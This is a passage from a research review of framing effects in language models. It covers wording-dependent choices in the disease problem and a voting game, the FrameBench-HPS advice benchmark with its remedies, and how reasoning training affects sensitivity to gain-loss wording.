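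For later models the question is more open. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o kept choosing the gamble when the outbreak text said "400 people will die for certain". That phrase fixes the probability but doesn't strictly rule out more than 400 deaths. An experimenter can check whether this matters by adding "exactly" or by describing both options in full. Asking the model how it interpreted the number gives weaker evidence, because its explanation may have little to do with what produced its choice.

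### What a speaker's wording gives away

Two wordings may convey different information even when they give the same exact quantity. A glass with water up to the middle is both half full and half empty, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it was full before. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing effects and rationality* describes an experiment in which participants received one full glass and one empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Participants chose the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup, responding to a history that the phrase suggested but nobody had mentioned.

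Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. They argue that equivalent descriptions should get the same response only if they are information equivalent, meaning that the speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision. Another of their experiments shows how much a choice of words can reveal. Some participants had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had a die with five black sides and one white one. Each participant rolled their die six times and reported the result. When each colour came up three times, 83% of those for whom black was rare reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those for whom black was common.

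Suppose a listener knows that each colour came up three times and thinks the two kinds of die are equally likely. If the speaker reports three black rolls, the probability that black is the rare colour is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker reports three white rolls, that probability is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. The two reports are logically equivalent, but a listener who drew the same conclusion from both would be ignoring evidence.

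The same reasoning applies to success rates. In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless, then described its record to a manager. Both teams had the same share of successful projects, but participants were more likely to give the success rate when the team was brilliant. A manager who hears a success rate therefore has some reason to think that the speaker admires the team.

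The case is weaker for a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. Sher and McKenzie gave people a neutral version of the disease problem, asked which programme they preferred and then had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described that option in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A speaker's wording of the sure option is therefore some evidence of their preference. But most participants mentioned both lives saved and deaths when they described the gamble, whereas in the original disease problem both options are worded as gains or both as losses. McKenzie and colleagues know of no evidence that wording both as gains gives a listener any information in favour of the sure option.

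A language model learns from text by people who chose their words for reasons, so it may associate "85% survive" with a treatment that does better than usual, even without being told who is speaking. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the wordings at random, so they carry no such information, but neither a model nor a human participant normally knows this.

Outside the laboratory, it matters who chose the wording. A surgeon who quotes a success rate may be conveying a judgement based on many operations, while a patient who restates a leaflet's success rate as a failure rate is mostly revealing worry. If a model then rates the operation less favourably, it has treated that worry as medical evidence. One way to test for this would be to tell the model that a coin toss decided the wording. If inferences about the speaker caused the shift, and the model understands what it was told about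 the coin toss, the shift should shrink.

McKenzie and colleagues raise another objection, which would apply even if the two descriptions carried identical information. A person's preferences may not be precise enough to settle a choice. Someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 can reasonably either buy it or leave it at $15. Likewise, someone with no settled view on whether 200 certain survivors are better than a one-in-three chance of 600 can reasonably choose either programme. If the wording determines which one they choose, neither choice is an error. Many people seem to take this view of their own answers. In two experiments that Deborah Frisch published in 1993, only 69% and 47% of the people who had changed their choice between the two versions of the disease problem agreed afterwards that both versions called for the same treatment.

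This may excuse a model's individual answers, but the inconsistency is still a problem for anyone who relies on them. A health ministry that asks a model which programme to fund would not want the answer to depend on which official wrote the summary, even if both programmes are defensible.

### A voting game in two wordings

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested far more models than the studies of the disease problem did. They gave 82 models from 11 families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, two versions of a voting game. Each model answered each version 20 times at a temperature of 0.1, for 3,280 responses in all. In paraphrase, the two versions are:

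- **Individual wording:** Every living human has to pick A or B. You survive if you pick A. You die if you pick B and B gets less than 50% of the vote.
- **Collective wording:** If A gets more than 50% of the vote, everyone who picked B dies. If B gets more than 50%, nobody dies.

Both versions add that everyone will learn the result, and ask which option the model would choose if it were a living person. Wang and Zhang call B the cooperative option. The models chose it in 70 of 1,640 runs (4.3%) under the individual wording and in 1,128 of 1,640 (68.8%) under the collective wording. Excluding replies that did not clearly choose either option (98 and 166, respectively), the shares are 4.5% and 76.5%.

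Wang and Zhang describe the two versions as logically equivalent. Going through the cases one by one shows that they nearly are:

| Share picking B | Your pick | Individual wording | Collective wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | A | Survive | Survive (implied) |
| Under 50% | B | Die | Die |
| Exactly 50% | A | Survive | No outcome given |
| Exactly 50% | B | Survive (implied) | No outcome given |
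| Over 50% | A | Survive | Survive |
| Over 50% | B | Survive (implied) | Survive |

In Wang and Zhang's table, everyone survives a tie under both wordings, but the collective wording covers only cases where one side has a majority. Strictly speaking, the two versions therefore fail the test, though the gap is too small to explain the result. Even if eight billion people voted by tossing fair coins, the chance of an exact tie would be only about 1 in 100,000.

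The more important difference is in what the reader has to work out. The individual wording states that A is safe but omits what happens to anyone else. The collective wording never states that A is always safe, and it links everyone's survival to B. Everyone would also survive if everyone picked A, but neither wording states this.

That makes "cooperative" a doubtful name for B. Picking B puts the voter at risk, and it helps other people only if some of them also pick B and the extra vote brings B up to the threshold. The sensible choice therefore depends on how the voter expects others to vote, and the wording can reasonably change that expectation. If everyone reads a text that links B to everyone surviving, more people will probably pick B, which makes B safer and more useful. A model could therefore consistently give different answers to the two versions, even if the payoffs were identical.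 It might also treat the collective wording as evidence that the writer favours B.

*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) distinguishes equivalency framing, which describes the same facts in different words, from emphasis framing, which draws attention to different considerations. Wang and Zhang's wordings describe nearly the same payoffs but work much like emphasis framing. They contrast individual with collective survival rather than gains with losses, and both wordings mention survival as well as death. The 64.5-point difference is therefore not comparable with the framing gaps from the disease problem and is not evidence of loss aversion.

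Models in many families picked B more often under the collective wording than under the individual one, but the size of the shift varied. The share of runs picking B rose from 0% to 85% for Llama models, from 0% to 100% for Mistral, and from 0% to 38% for Gemini. Claude models picked A in all 210 clear answers under the individual wording and B in all 200 under the collective wording. DeepSeek models rose only from 25% to 35%, which could be chance. The Mistral and DeepSeek figures come from just three models each, and repeated runs add little information at such a low temperature. Wang and Zhang's significance tests treat every run as separate evidence, so they overstate the certainty of each family's results.

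Shifts were smaller in responses with a visible reasoning step, ranging from 0.3% to 25.4%, compared with 5.4% to 81.1% for the rest. This was an exploratory comparison between subsets of the responses, so other differences between the models may explain the gap.

The experiment shows that a large and varied set of models can nearly reverse their votes when the prompt spells out a different part of almost the same rules. It used only one pair of prompts, though, and no human participants, so it can't show whether people would vote differently. It also can't support Wang and Zhang's hypothesis that isolation makes models more sensitive to wording, because the models couldn't communicate in any condition. A cleaner test would spell out every row of the table in both versions and tell the model how many other people are expected to pick B.

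## Advice and risk ratings when odds are stated as success or failure

People who ask a language model for advice usually describe one plan and its odds and ask whether to go ahead, rather than offering a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. Wording can still affect the advice, because the same odds can be stated as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure. This is attribute framing, in which one feature of the plan, here its odds, is described either positively or negatively.

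### A medicine that helped 70 patients in 100

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, ran an early test of attribute framing with GPT-3.5. Their prompts described a trial of a medicine on 100 ill patients. One version mentioned the 70 patients who improved and the other mentioned the 30 who did not. The model had to say how a hypothetical doctor would rate the medicine's efficacy from 1 to 7. It answered 5 in all 11 runs of the positive version and 4 in all 11 runs of the negative one. About 80 online workers who answered nearly the same question gave average ratings of 5.2 for the positive version and 4.6 for the negative one.

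The model and the people shifted in the same direction, but the sizes of the shifts are hard to compare. GPT-3.5 gave whole numbers that never varied between runs, so it could not have shown a shift of 0.6. If its rating was on the border between 4 and 5, a very slight framing effect would have moved it a full point.

Loss aversion is a common explanation of framing in humans. Suri and colleagues reasoned that it can't be at work in a language model, so patterns in language may produce part of the effect in humans too. This is less surprising for attribute framing, which is usually explained by word associations rather than loss aversion.

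### The same odds in 240 decisions

The most thorough test of advice so far is in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026), for which Zhang, Cui and colleagues built a set of prompts called FrameBench-HPS. GPT-5 drafted 288 scenarios, and the researchers chose and revised 240 of them, 60 in each of four domains: healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Each scenario appears with four different chances of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), each in three wordings, which makes 2,880 prompts.

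In one scenario, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's start-up. The user reports either a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome (gain wording) or a 40% chance that the outcome will not be positive (loss wording), and in both cases ends by asking what to do. A third, "neutral" wording gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome. Because that also names the good outcome, the main comparison is between the gain and loss wordings.

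The model has to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk of the plan from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues then compare its answers to the two wordings with three measures:

- **Category change:** the two recommendations differ in any way.
- **Direct reversal:** one recommendation is "yes" and the other is "no".
- **Risk shift:** the risk rating under loss wording minus the rating under gain wording.

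Suppose a model answers "yes" with a risk rating of 3 when given "60% chance of success", and "uncertain" with a risk rating of 4 when given "40% chance of not succeeding". This pair counts as a category change but not a direct reversal, and the risk shift is 4 − 3 = +1. If the second answer were "no", the pair would count as both a category change and a direct reversal.

### How the advice changed

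Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, all less capable than the best models of December 2026, at a temperature of zero. They compared answers in 6,644 groups, each containing one model's valid answers to all three wordings of the same scenario at the same probability. The recommendation changed between gain and loss wording in 2,153 groups, or 32.4% (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 34.4%). They calculated the interval by resampling whole scenarios, so it reflects differences between scenarios as well as between individual answers.

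Only 42 groups (0.63%) contained a direct reversal. In the other 2,111 groups where the advice changed (98.1% of all changes), one of the two answers was "uncertain", so a test that counted only reversals would have missed them. Loss wording moved the advice one step towards "no" in 92% of the changed groups. In 1,301 groups, the answer went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain".

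| Model | Category change | Direct reversal | Risk shift | Actionability, loss minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 | 0.25 |

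Excluding GPT-4o-mini, the oldest and one of the smallest models in the set, lowers the average rate of category change considerably, to about 27%. The wording changed about a third of the recommendations from the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger share than for some models that usually answer directly. Zhang and colleagues did not put the same questions to people, so there is no human benchmark for these rates.

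The average risk shift was 0.285 points, equivalent to the rating rising by a full point in 28 or 29 of every 100 pairs and staying the same in the rest. The shift was positive in every model. It shrank as the chance of success rose, from 0.535 at 20% to 0.287 at 40%, 0.209 at 60% and 0.109 at 80%. At 20%, where the wording mattered most, the loss version states the 80% chance of not succeeding, while the gain version leaves the reader to work it out.

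### Firmer advice under loss wording

The last column of the table covers "actionability", which the models also rated from 1 to 5 according to how strongly each answer supports a concrete course of action. Zhang and colleagues subtract the loss score from the gain score here, the opposite of what they do for risk, so their average of −0.230 means that actionability was higher under loss wording. The table reverses the sign so that a positive number means a higher score under loss wording, as it does for risk.

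Loss wording can lead to firmer advice because advice against doing something is also concrete, and "no" commits the adviser more than "uncertain" does. The results at different odds fit this explanation. At a 20% chance of success, actionability was 0.547 points higher under loss wording, whereas at 80% it was 0.065 points lower. The models' ratings of their own confidence followed the same pattern, rising by 0.794 under loss wording at 20% odds and falling by 0.138 at 80%. Loss wording probably turns many hesitant answers about long shots into a clear "no", and some clear "yes" answers about good bets into hesitation.

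The models gave all these scores to their own answers, and the prompt didn't explain what a 1 or a 5 meant. To find out whether readers would notice a difference, Zhang and colleagues asked three people with computer-science backgrounds to read 140 pairs of responses, 20 from each model. The readers did not know which model or wording had produced a response and did not see the model's scores. They rated each response from 1 to 5 on three questions.

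| What the readers rated | Gain wording | Loss wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How risky the response makes the plan sound | 3.24 | 3.51 | 0.27 |
| How directly it guides the user | 3.23 | 3.55 | 0.32 |
| How certain it sounds | 3.36 | 3.44 | 0.08 |

The differences in risk and directness were statistically significant, but the difference in certainty was not. The readers' risk ratings correlated fairly closely with the models' own risk scores (0.70). The correlations were weaker between directness and actionability (0.31) and between how certain a response sounded and the model's stated confidence (0.41). The large shifts in confidence scores are therefore a poor guide to what a user would notice in the text.

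The readers often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.57 for risk and 0.42 for certainty. Some responses may have repeated the wording of the prompt, which would have let a reader guess the condition. Still, the risk that readers perceived rose on average by almost the same amount as the models' own scores.

### How much of it is chance?

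In the main experiment, each model answered each prompt once. Even at a temperature of zero, a commercial model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so some of the category changes could have happened without any change of wording.

Zhang and colleagues measured this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 32 of the scenarios. They rewrote the prompts by hand in a more conversational style and collected three answers to the gain wording and three to the loss wording for every scenario, probability and model.

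Three answers to the same wording form three pairs, which can differ only by chance. Pairing each answer to the gain wording with each answer to the loss wording forms nine more, which can differ by chance or because of the wording. The recommendations differed in 7.1% of same-wording pairs and 34.3% of different-wording pairs. If the wording had no effect, the two rates would be about the same, so chance can explain only a small part of the disagreement between wordings.

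The experiment also shows that the effect doesn't depend on the stiff style of the original templates. On these 32 scenarios, the recommendation changed in 36.8% of gain-loss pairs with the templates and in 34.2% with the conversational versions, a difference that could easily be chance. (These two figures match the first run with the first, the second with the second and so on, which is why the latter differs slightly from 34.3%.)

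Although the average was stable, not every model's rate was. With the conversational prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 14.1% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0% and GPT-4o-mini in 56.5%. Gemini's rate is less than half its rate in the main experiment, and Claude's is about nine points higher. Either the new style or the smaller set of scenarios could explain these differences. A ranking of models by sensitivity to wording may therefore not hold for a different set of prompts.

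### Two remedies

Zhang and colleagues used the same 32 scenarios and three models to test two ways of making the advice more consistent, neither of which requires retraining.

**Stating both probabilities.** What Zhang and colleagues call probability canonicalization replaces the user's statement of the odds before the model reads the prompt. A 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of not succeeding both become a sentence giving a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome. The model then answers as usual.

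**Telling the model to ignore the wording.** An instruction is placed before the user's unchanged sentence. It tells the model to identify the probabilities of both success and failure, then base its advice on them and the facts of the case, however the user phrased the odds. If the model lacks necessary information, it should say what is missing.

| Condition | Category change | Direct reversal | Risk shift |
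|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational prompt, no remedy | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.363 |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.010 |
| Instruction to ignore the wording | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.154 |

Stating both probabilities removes the difference in wording that the experiment was testing. Both versions of the start-up question then contain the same sentence about the odds, so the model answers the same prompt twice and only chance can make its answers differ. The 6.7% result is consistent with this, since it is about the level of chance variation. Stating both probabilities is useful in practice, but the result is not evidence that the models became less sensitive to wording.

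A harder test would state both probabilities in both versions and vary only which comes first. DeKay's experiment with people was closer to this, and some of the framing effect remained.

The combined sentence may not be neutral either, because it puts success first. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* reports that people who saw a treatment's survival rates, with or without its mortality rates, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only the mortality rates. If language models respond similarly, stating both probabilities would make their advice consistent mainly by moving it closer to the advice they give under gain wording.

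Software would also have to find the odds in a message. Each test prompt had a single probability in a known position, but a real message may contain several, or a vague phrase such as "it usually works". If the software misread the odds, it would give the model a false premise.

The instruction is a better test of whether a model can ignore the wording, because the two prompts still differ. It cut the rate of category change by about a third and the risk shift by more than half, but both stayed well above zero. The answer format may have limited the instruction's effect. It puts the recommendation first and the explanation last, so a model that answers directly gives its advice before it can write out the two probabilities. Asking for the probabilities first might work better, though Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

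Echterhoff and colleagues found a similar contrast with GPT-4, which became nearly consistent after rewriting the question but not after a warning about bias.

### Do other remedies carry over?

Two other methods sound relevant to gain-loss wording, but the evidence for them comes largely from different problems.

In *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026), the model answers a question, then rewrites the question in the opposite wording. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly, and revises its first answer to follow that guideline. This takes four calls to the model for each question.

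Lim and colleagues tested the method on eight small open models, using questions about stereotypes and discrimination. On a test called BBQ, where the model should decline to guess which of two people fits a stereotype, the method reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative questions by 92% on average. None of the tests stated odds as success or failure, and some of the paired wordings are not equivalent. For example, they treat "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as two framings of one stereotype, but either could be true without the other. The rewriting step could still be adapted to advice about risk, where the opposite wording is easy to define.

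In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues tested whether telling models to think carefully and consider only objective facts reduces framing effects. They used the framing test from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which presents two versions of each management decision that differ only in the element meant to trigger the bias. Accuracy on this test is how often an answer matches the one given without the trigger. Across GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% when the instruction was added.

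The same instruction lowered accuracy by 21 points on a test of how models weigh rewards now against rewards later, and by an average of 4.4 points across the 30 biases in this part of the benchmark. A general instruction to think carefully is therefore a poor substitute for a remedy aimed at the odds.

Huang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which alters a model's internal calculations while it runs. They estimated which pattern of internal activity accompanies biased answers and subtracted it. This reduced the share of biased answers by 27.9% for judgement and decision biases as a group, but they do not report a separate result for framing. It also lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average score on other tasks by 19 points.

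### Consistent advice can still be bad

A model that answered "no" to all 2,880 prompts would have a category-change rate of zero. FrameBench-HPS can't penalise this, because most of its scenarios have no correct answer. The start-up prompt, for example, mentions only a "positive financial outcome" and doesn't give the payout. Suppose the user loses the whole $8,000 if the company fails. If success pays back $10,000, a 60% chance of success returns $6,000 on average, which is less than the user invested. If success pays back $20,000, the average return is $12,000 and the investment looks attractive, at least to someone who can afford the risk. "Uncertain" is therefore a sensible answer to either wording, and a model that answers "yes" to both could be wrong both times.

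An adviser might reasonably change its advice when a user mentions the chance of failure, because the user may be worried. That worry would be no reason to rate the start-up itself as riskier. One phrase is weak evidence of worry, though, and the adviser could simply ask how much the user can afford to lose.

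## How reasoning training changes sensitivity to wording

Most of the models in the disease-problem experiments answered directly. Reasoning models work through a problem first, so they have a chance to notice that two descriptions mean the same thing. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik reported that gain-loss framing strongly affects conversational models but hardly affects reasoning models. Chandramouli and Gernand cite this result to explain why they tested no reasoning models. But the experiment behind it turned gains into losses instead of describing the same outcomes in two ways, so it measured the reflection effect and doesn't show whether reasoning models are less sensitive to wording.

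### Three pairs of gambles

Ge and colleagues tested 20 models. Seven were widely used models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The other 13 were open models, six of them snapshots from partway through training. None of the 20 is among the best models of December 2026. Each model chose between the two options in each of three pairs.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoff, A / B |
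|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 / 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 / 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 / 0.80 |

The paper's appendix shows that the loss version puts "lose" before the same amounts, and the chooser receives no money beforehand to offset the losses. In pair 2, the sure option therefore leaves the chooser 3,500 richer in the gain version and 3,500 poorer in the loss version.

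The researchers also varied the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. In some prompts they replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. Each model answered the resulting 324 questions ten times at a temperature of 1. For comparison, 360 Americans recruited online answered six questions each, and a hypothetical agent called *economicus* always chose the option with the higher average payoff. With losses, it chose the smaller average loss, so it switched options in all three pairs.

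### Two groups of models

Ge and colleagues compared two choosers by recording how often each picked a given option in every question and correlating the two sets of percentages. A correlation of 1 means the percentages rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The widely used models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with *economicus*, while GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5. The split remained in a test of eight models with three different openings to the prompt. The average correlation was 0.91 between two reasoning models and 0.31 between a reasoning model and a conversational one.

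Neither group behaved much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. People's correlation with *economicus* was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues chose gambles where people tend to depart from it.

Asking conversational models for a one-sentence explanation moved most of them closer to *economicus*, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. Neither request made them behave like reasoning models. The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model could answer before doing any arithmetic.

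### Why people looked less affected than conversational models

Ge and colleagues were surprised to find that the switch from gains to losses affected people less than it affected conversational models. They measured this with a score called frame consistency:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p(gain) and p(loss) are the shares of answers that pick the same option, say the gamble, in the two versions. The score is highest when the choice reverses completely. That is how *economicus* behaves, but other choosers can get a perfect score too, as pair 2 shows:

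| Chooser | Takes the gamble, gains | Takes the gamble, losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises average payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Sure gain, but gambles on losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The third chooser shows the textbook reflection effect, which the formula scores as perfectly consistent. Someone who is cautious in both versions gets the worst possible score, despite choosing consistently. To measure the effect of wording alone, the formula would have to compare p(gain) with p(loss) directly, so that making the same choice twice scored 1.

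The formula may therefore explain the surprising result. If people reversed their preferences in the usual way, they scored well because of the effect the experiment was meant to detect. The formula also favours a divided group. If half of the participants take the gamble when facing losses, the score for that pair can't fall below 0.5, whereas a model that always gives the same answer can score 0. The comparison is not evidence that people are less sensitive to wording than conversational models.

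### What the fitted curves can and can't tell

Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices. It has an exponent for the value curve and a parameter for probability weighting, as in the 1992 version, and adds two parameters for decisiveness, one for gains and one for losses. If u(A) and u(B) are the subjective values of the options and β is decisiveness, the probability of choosing A is:

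P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (u(A) − u(B))))

Suppose A is better by 0.1. With β = 1,000, the upper limit that the researchers allowed, the model practically always chooses A. With β = 0.01, the lower limit, it chooses A 50.02% of the time, which is a coin toss. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 differ most clearly here:

| Model | Value exponent | Probability weighting | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses |
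|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 |

(These are the fits to gambles with stated odds.)

GPT-5.1 almost always picked the option that the fitted curves favour. In the fit for GPT-4.1, choices are decisive between gains and random between losses, but this fit matches the model's actual choices much less well (a correlation of 0.55, compared with 1.00 for GPT-5.1). The fit for people was similar, with a decisiveness of 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses.

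The other two columns are much less reliable. Ge and colleagues warn that the data may not be enough to identify the parameters, so very different values could predict the same choices. For example, when every outcome is a loss, the data can't separate loss aversion from decisiveness in their standard version of prospect theory, and the remaining parameters can shift to compensate. For people, the value exponent is 0.87 in one version and 0.04 in the other, though both fit with the same average error.

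GPT-5.1 shows the problem even within one version. Its fitted exponent is 0.87, but the 95% confidence interval is 1.28 to 1.35. The researchers obtained the interval by refitting the curves to simulated choices, and the refits probably settled on a different solution that fit equally well. The value curve flattens as gains grow if the exponent is below 1 and steepens if it is above 1, so the fit doesn't establish even the basic shape of GPT-5.1's curve. The difference in decisiveness is more reliable because it is visible in the raw answers.

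### Which part of training matters?

GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 differ in many ways besides reasoning, and OpenAI does not publish the details. Open models allow closer comparisons, because some developers release a conversational and a reasoning version of the same model.

| Conversational → reasoning version | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57 → 1,000 | 0.01 → 403 |
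| Qwen3-30B-Instruct → Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 56 → 726 | 0.01 → 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct → Olmo-3-7B-Think | 215 → 1,000 | 121 → 1,000 |

In every pair, the reasoning version was more decisive and closer to *economicus*. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is probably the main difference between the two groups.

The training snapshots of Olmo 3 suggest when the difference arises. Developers train such a model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for answers that a program can check. With stated odds, the Think version already behaved almost like *economicus* after the first stage, and the later stages changed little. But with lists of past outcomes, the 7B Think model became far more decisive between the first stage and the second, with its decisiveness for gains rising from 22 to 1,000. The example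 answers may teach a model to multiply odds by payoffs but not to estimate the odds itself.

The reasoning versions also tend to write out more steps before they answer, so comparing the pairs can't show whether training changed the models' preferences or just let them do more calculation.

Other researchers have looked for the origin of biases earlier in training. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that three biases were stronger in models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Instruct. The three included the certainty effect, an extra attraction to sure outcomes, but not gain-loss framing. Instruction training might create such biases or only bring out tendencies from pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text.

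*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes swapping instruction data between models to test whether biases come from that data or from pretraining. Models that share instruction data should develop similar biases if the data is the source, but keep their own patterns if pretraining is. As the title indicates, pretraining plants the biases and later training modifies them. This fits the Olmo result only loosely, since Ge and colleagues studied risky choices and not a broad set of biases.

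### Human-like preferences, rational beliefs

Before reasoning models became common, some model choices seemed to become more human-like as models advanced. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models released between 2022 and 2024: the large models GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, plus a predecessor and a smaller relative of each. They asked 16 classic questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, collected 100 responses per question at a temperature of 0.5, and classed each response as rational, human-like or neither.

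One preference question, the problem with two starting sums that Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3, is a true test of gain-loss wording. Two others also concern how people treat gains and losses or respond to presentation.

| Question | Human-like pattern | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 or $2,000 first, same final amounts | Take the sure option, then the gamble | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
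| 50:50 bet to win $110 or lose $100 | Turn it down | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Five-minute drive to save $5 on a $15 or a $125 calculator | Drive only for the cheaper one | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

(Percentages are shares of responses that matched the human-like pattern.)

The first row is striking because each prompt contained both versions of the problem, yet three of the four models contradicted themselves in 100 out of 100 responses. Llama 3 70B chose the sure option for both versions. The second row is weaker evidence of a mistake, since a cautious person may turn down a small bet.

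Across the four families, the newer large models were 23 percentage points less likely than their predecessors to answer preference questions rationally, and 27 points more likely to answer them like people. On belief questions, rational answers rose by 41 points and human-like ones fell by 33. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions but mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions.

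Some of the models' rational beliefs may be memorised. All four large models solved the classic puzzle about a job and an activist group, but their prompt reproduced the well-known text almost word for word. Jev 1.13.0 got an edited version of the puzzle wrong. Memorisation is a less plausible explanation for results on a forecasting task that used freshly simulated numbers. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the next value with almost no bias, but when predicting five steps ahead they made the human error of expecting recent levels to persist too long.

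Bini and colleagues suggest that models' preferences became more human-like because developers increasingly trained them on human ratings of their answers. They did not test this, and newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. They also did not include any reasoning models, so the trend may have ended with the models of 2024. The results of Ge and colleagues suggest that it may even have reversed, at least when one option pays more on average.

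The researchers also tried to correct the biases. They told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility theory. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs, though the second increase was only marginally significant. On the three questions most closely related to prospect theory, they then added more help to this instruction:

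- A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility changed the share of rational answers by −10 points, which could be chance.
- A summary of the human errors described by prospect theory, with a warning to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points and raised the share of human-like ones by 20.

Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Another possibility is that the summary works as a cue, because it describes in detail what people usually choose. The answer format probably also contributed, since it asked for the choice before the explanation and limited the explanation to 50 words.

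### Reasoning models that still change their answers

In the advice study by Zhang and colleagues, the wording of the odds changed the recommendation category in about a third of cases for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the three models that behaved most like *economicus* in the other study, so the choice of models can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ.

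Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested more directly whether reasoning helps. He gave seven models from four families 30 management decisions from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases including framing. Within each family, he compared answers with and without reasoning. He could switch reasoning on or off in the same model for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but not for the open-model pairs.

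Kraishan's score is the shift in the average answer between two versions of a decision, divided by the length of the answer scale. If the average moves from 6 to 5 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.1. The average score, ignoring direction, was 0.031 higher with reasoning than without (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). This difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that reasoning helped. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts either. In Claude Haiku 4.5, average reasoning length rose from zero to about 600 tokens (short pieces of text) without a detectable change in bias.

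These comparisons pool all six biases, and framing contributed only five decisions. On those five, all seven models' answers shifted in the opposite direction to the usual human pattern. A model that shifts this way is still sensitive to framing, but a test for the human pattern alone would miss it. Because there were so few decisions, all from one benchmark, the reversal may also reflect the wording of that benchmark's questions.

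Other results favour reasoning models. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models in *The Bias is in the Details*. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview avoided the biased answer in 84.5% of its framing responses, but Phi-4, a conversational model, did almost as well, at 82.2%. Wang and Zhang's exploratory comparison in the voting game also favoured responses with visible reasoning.

### Explaining the disagreement

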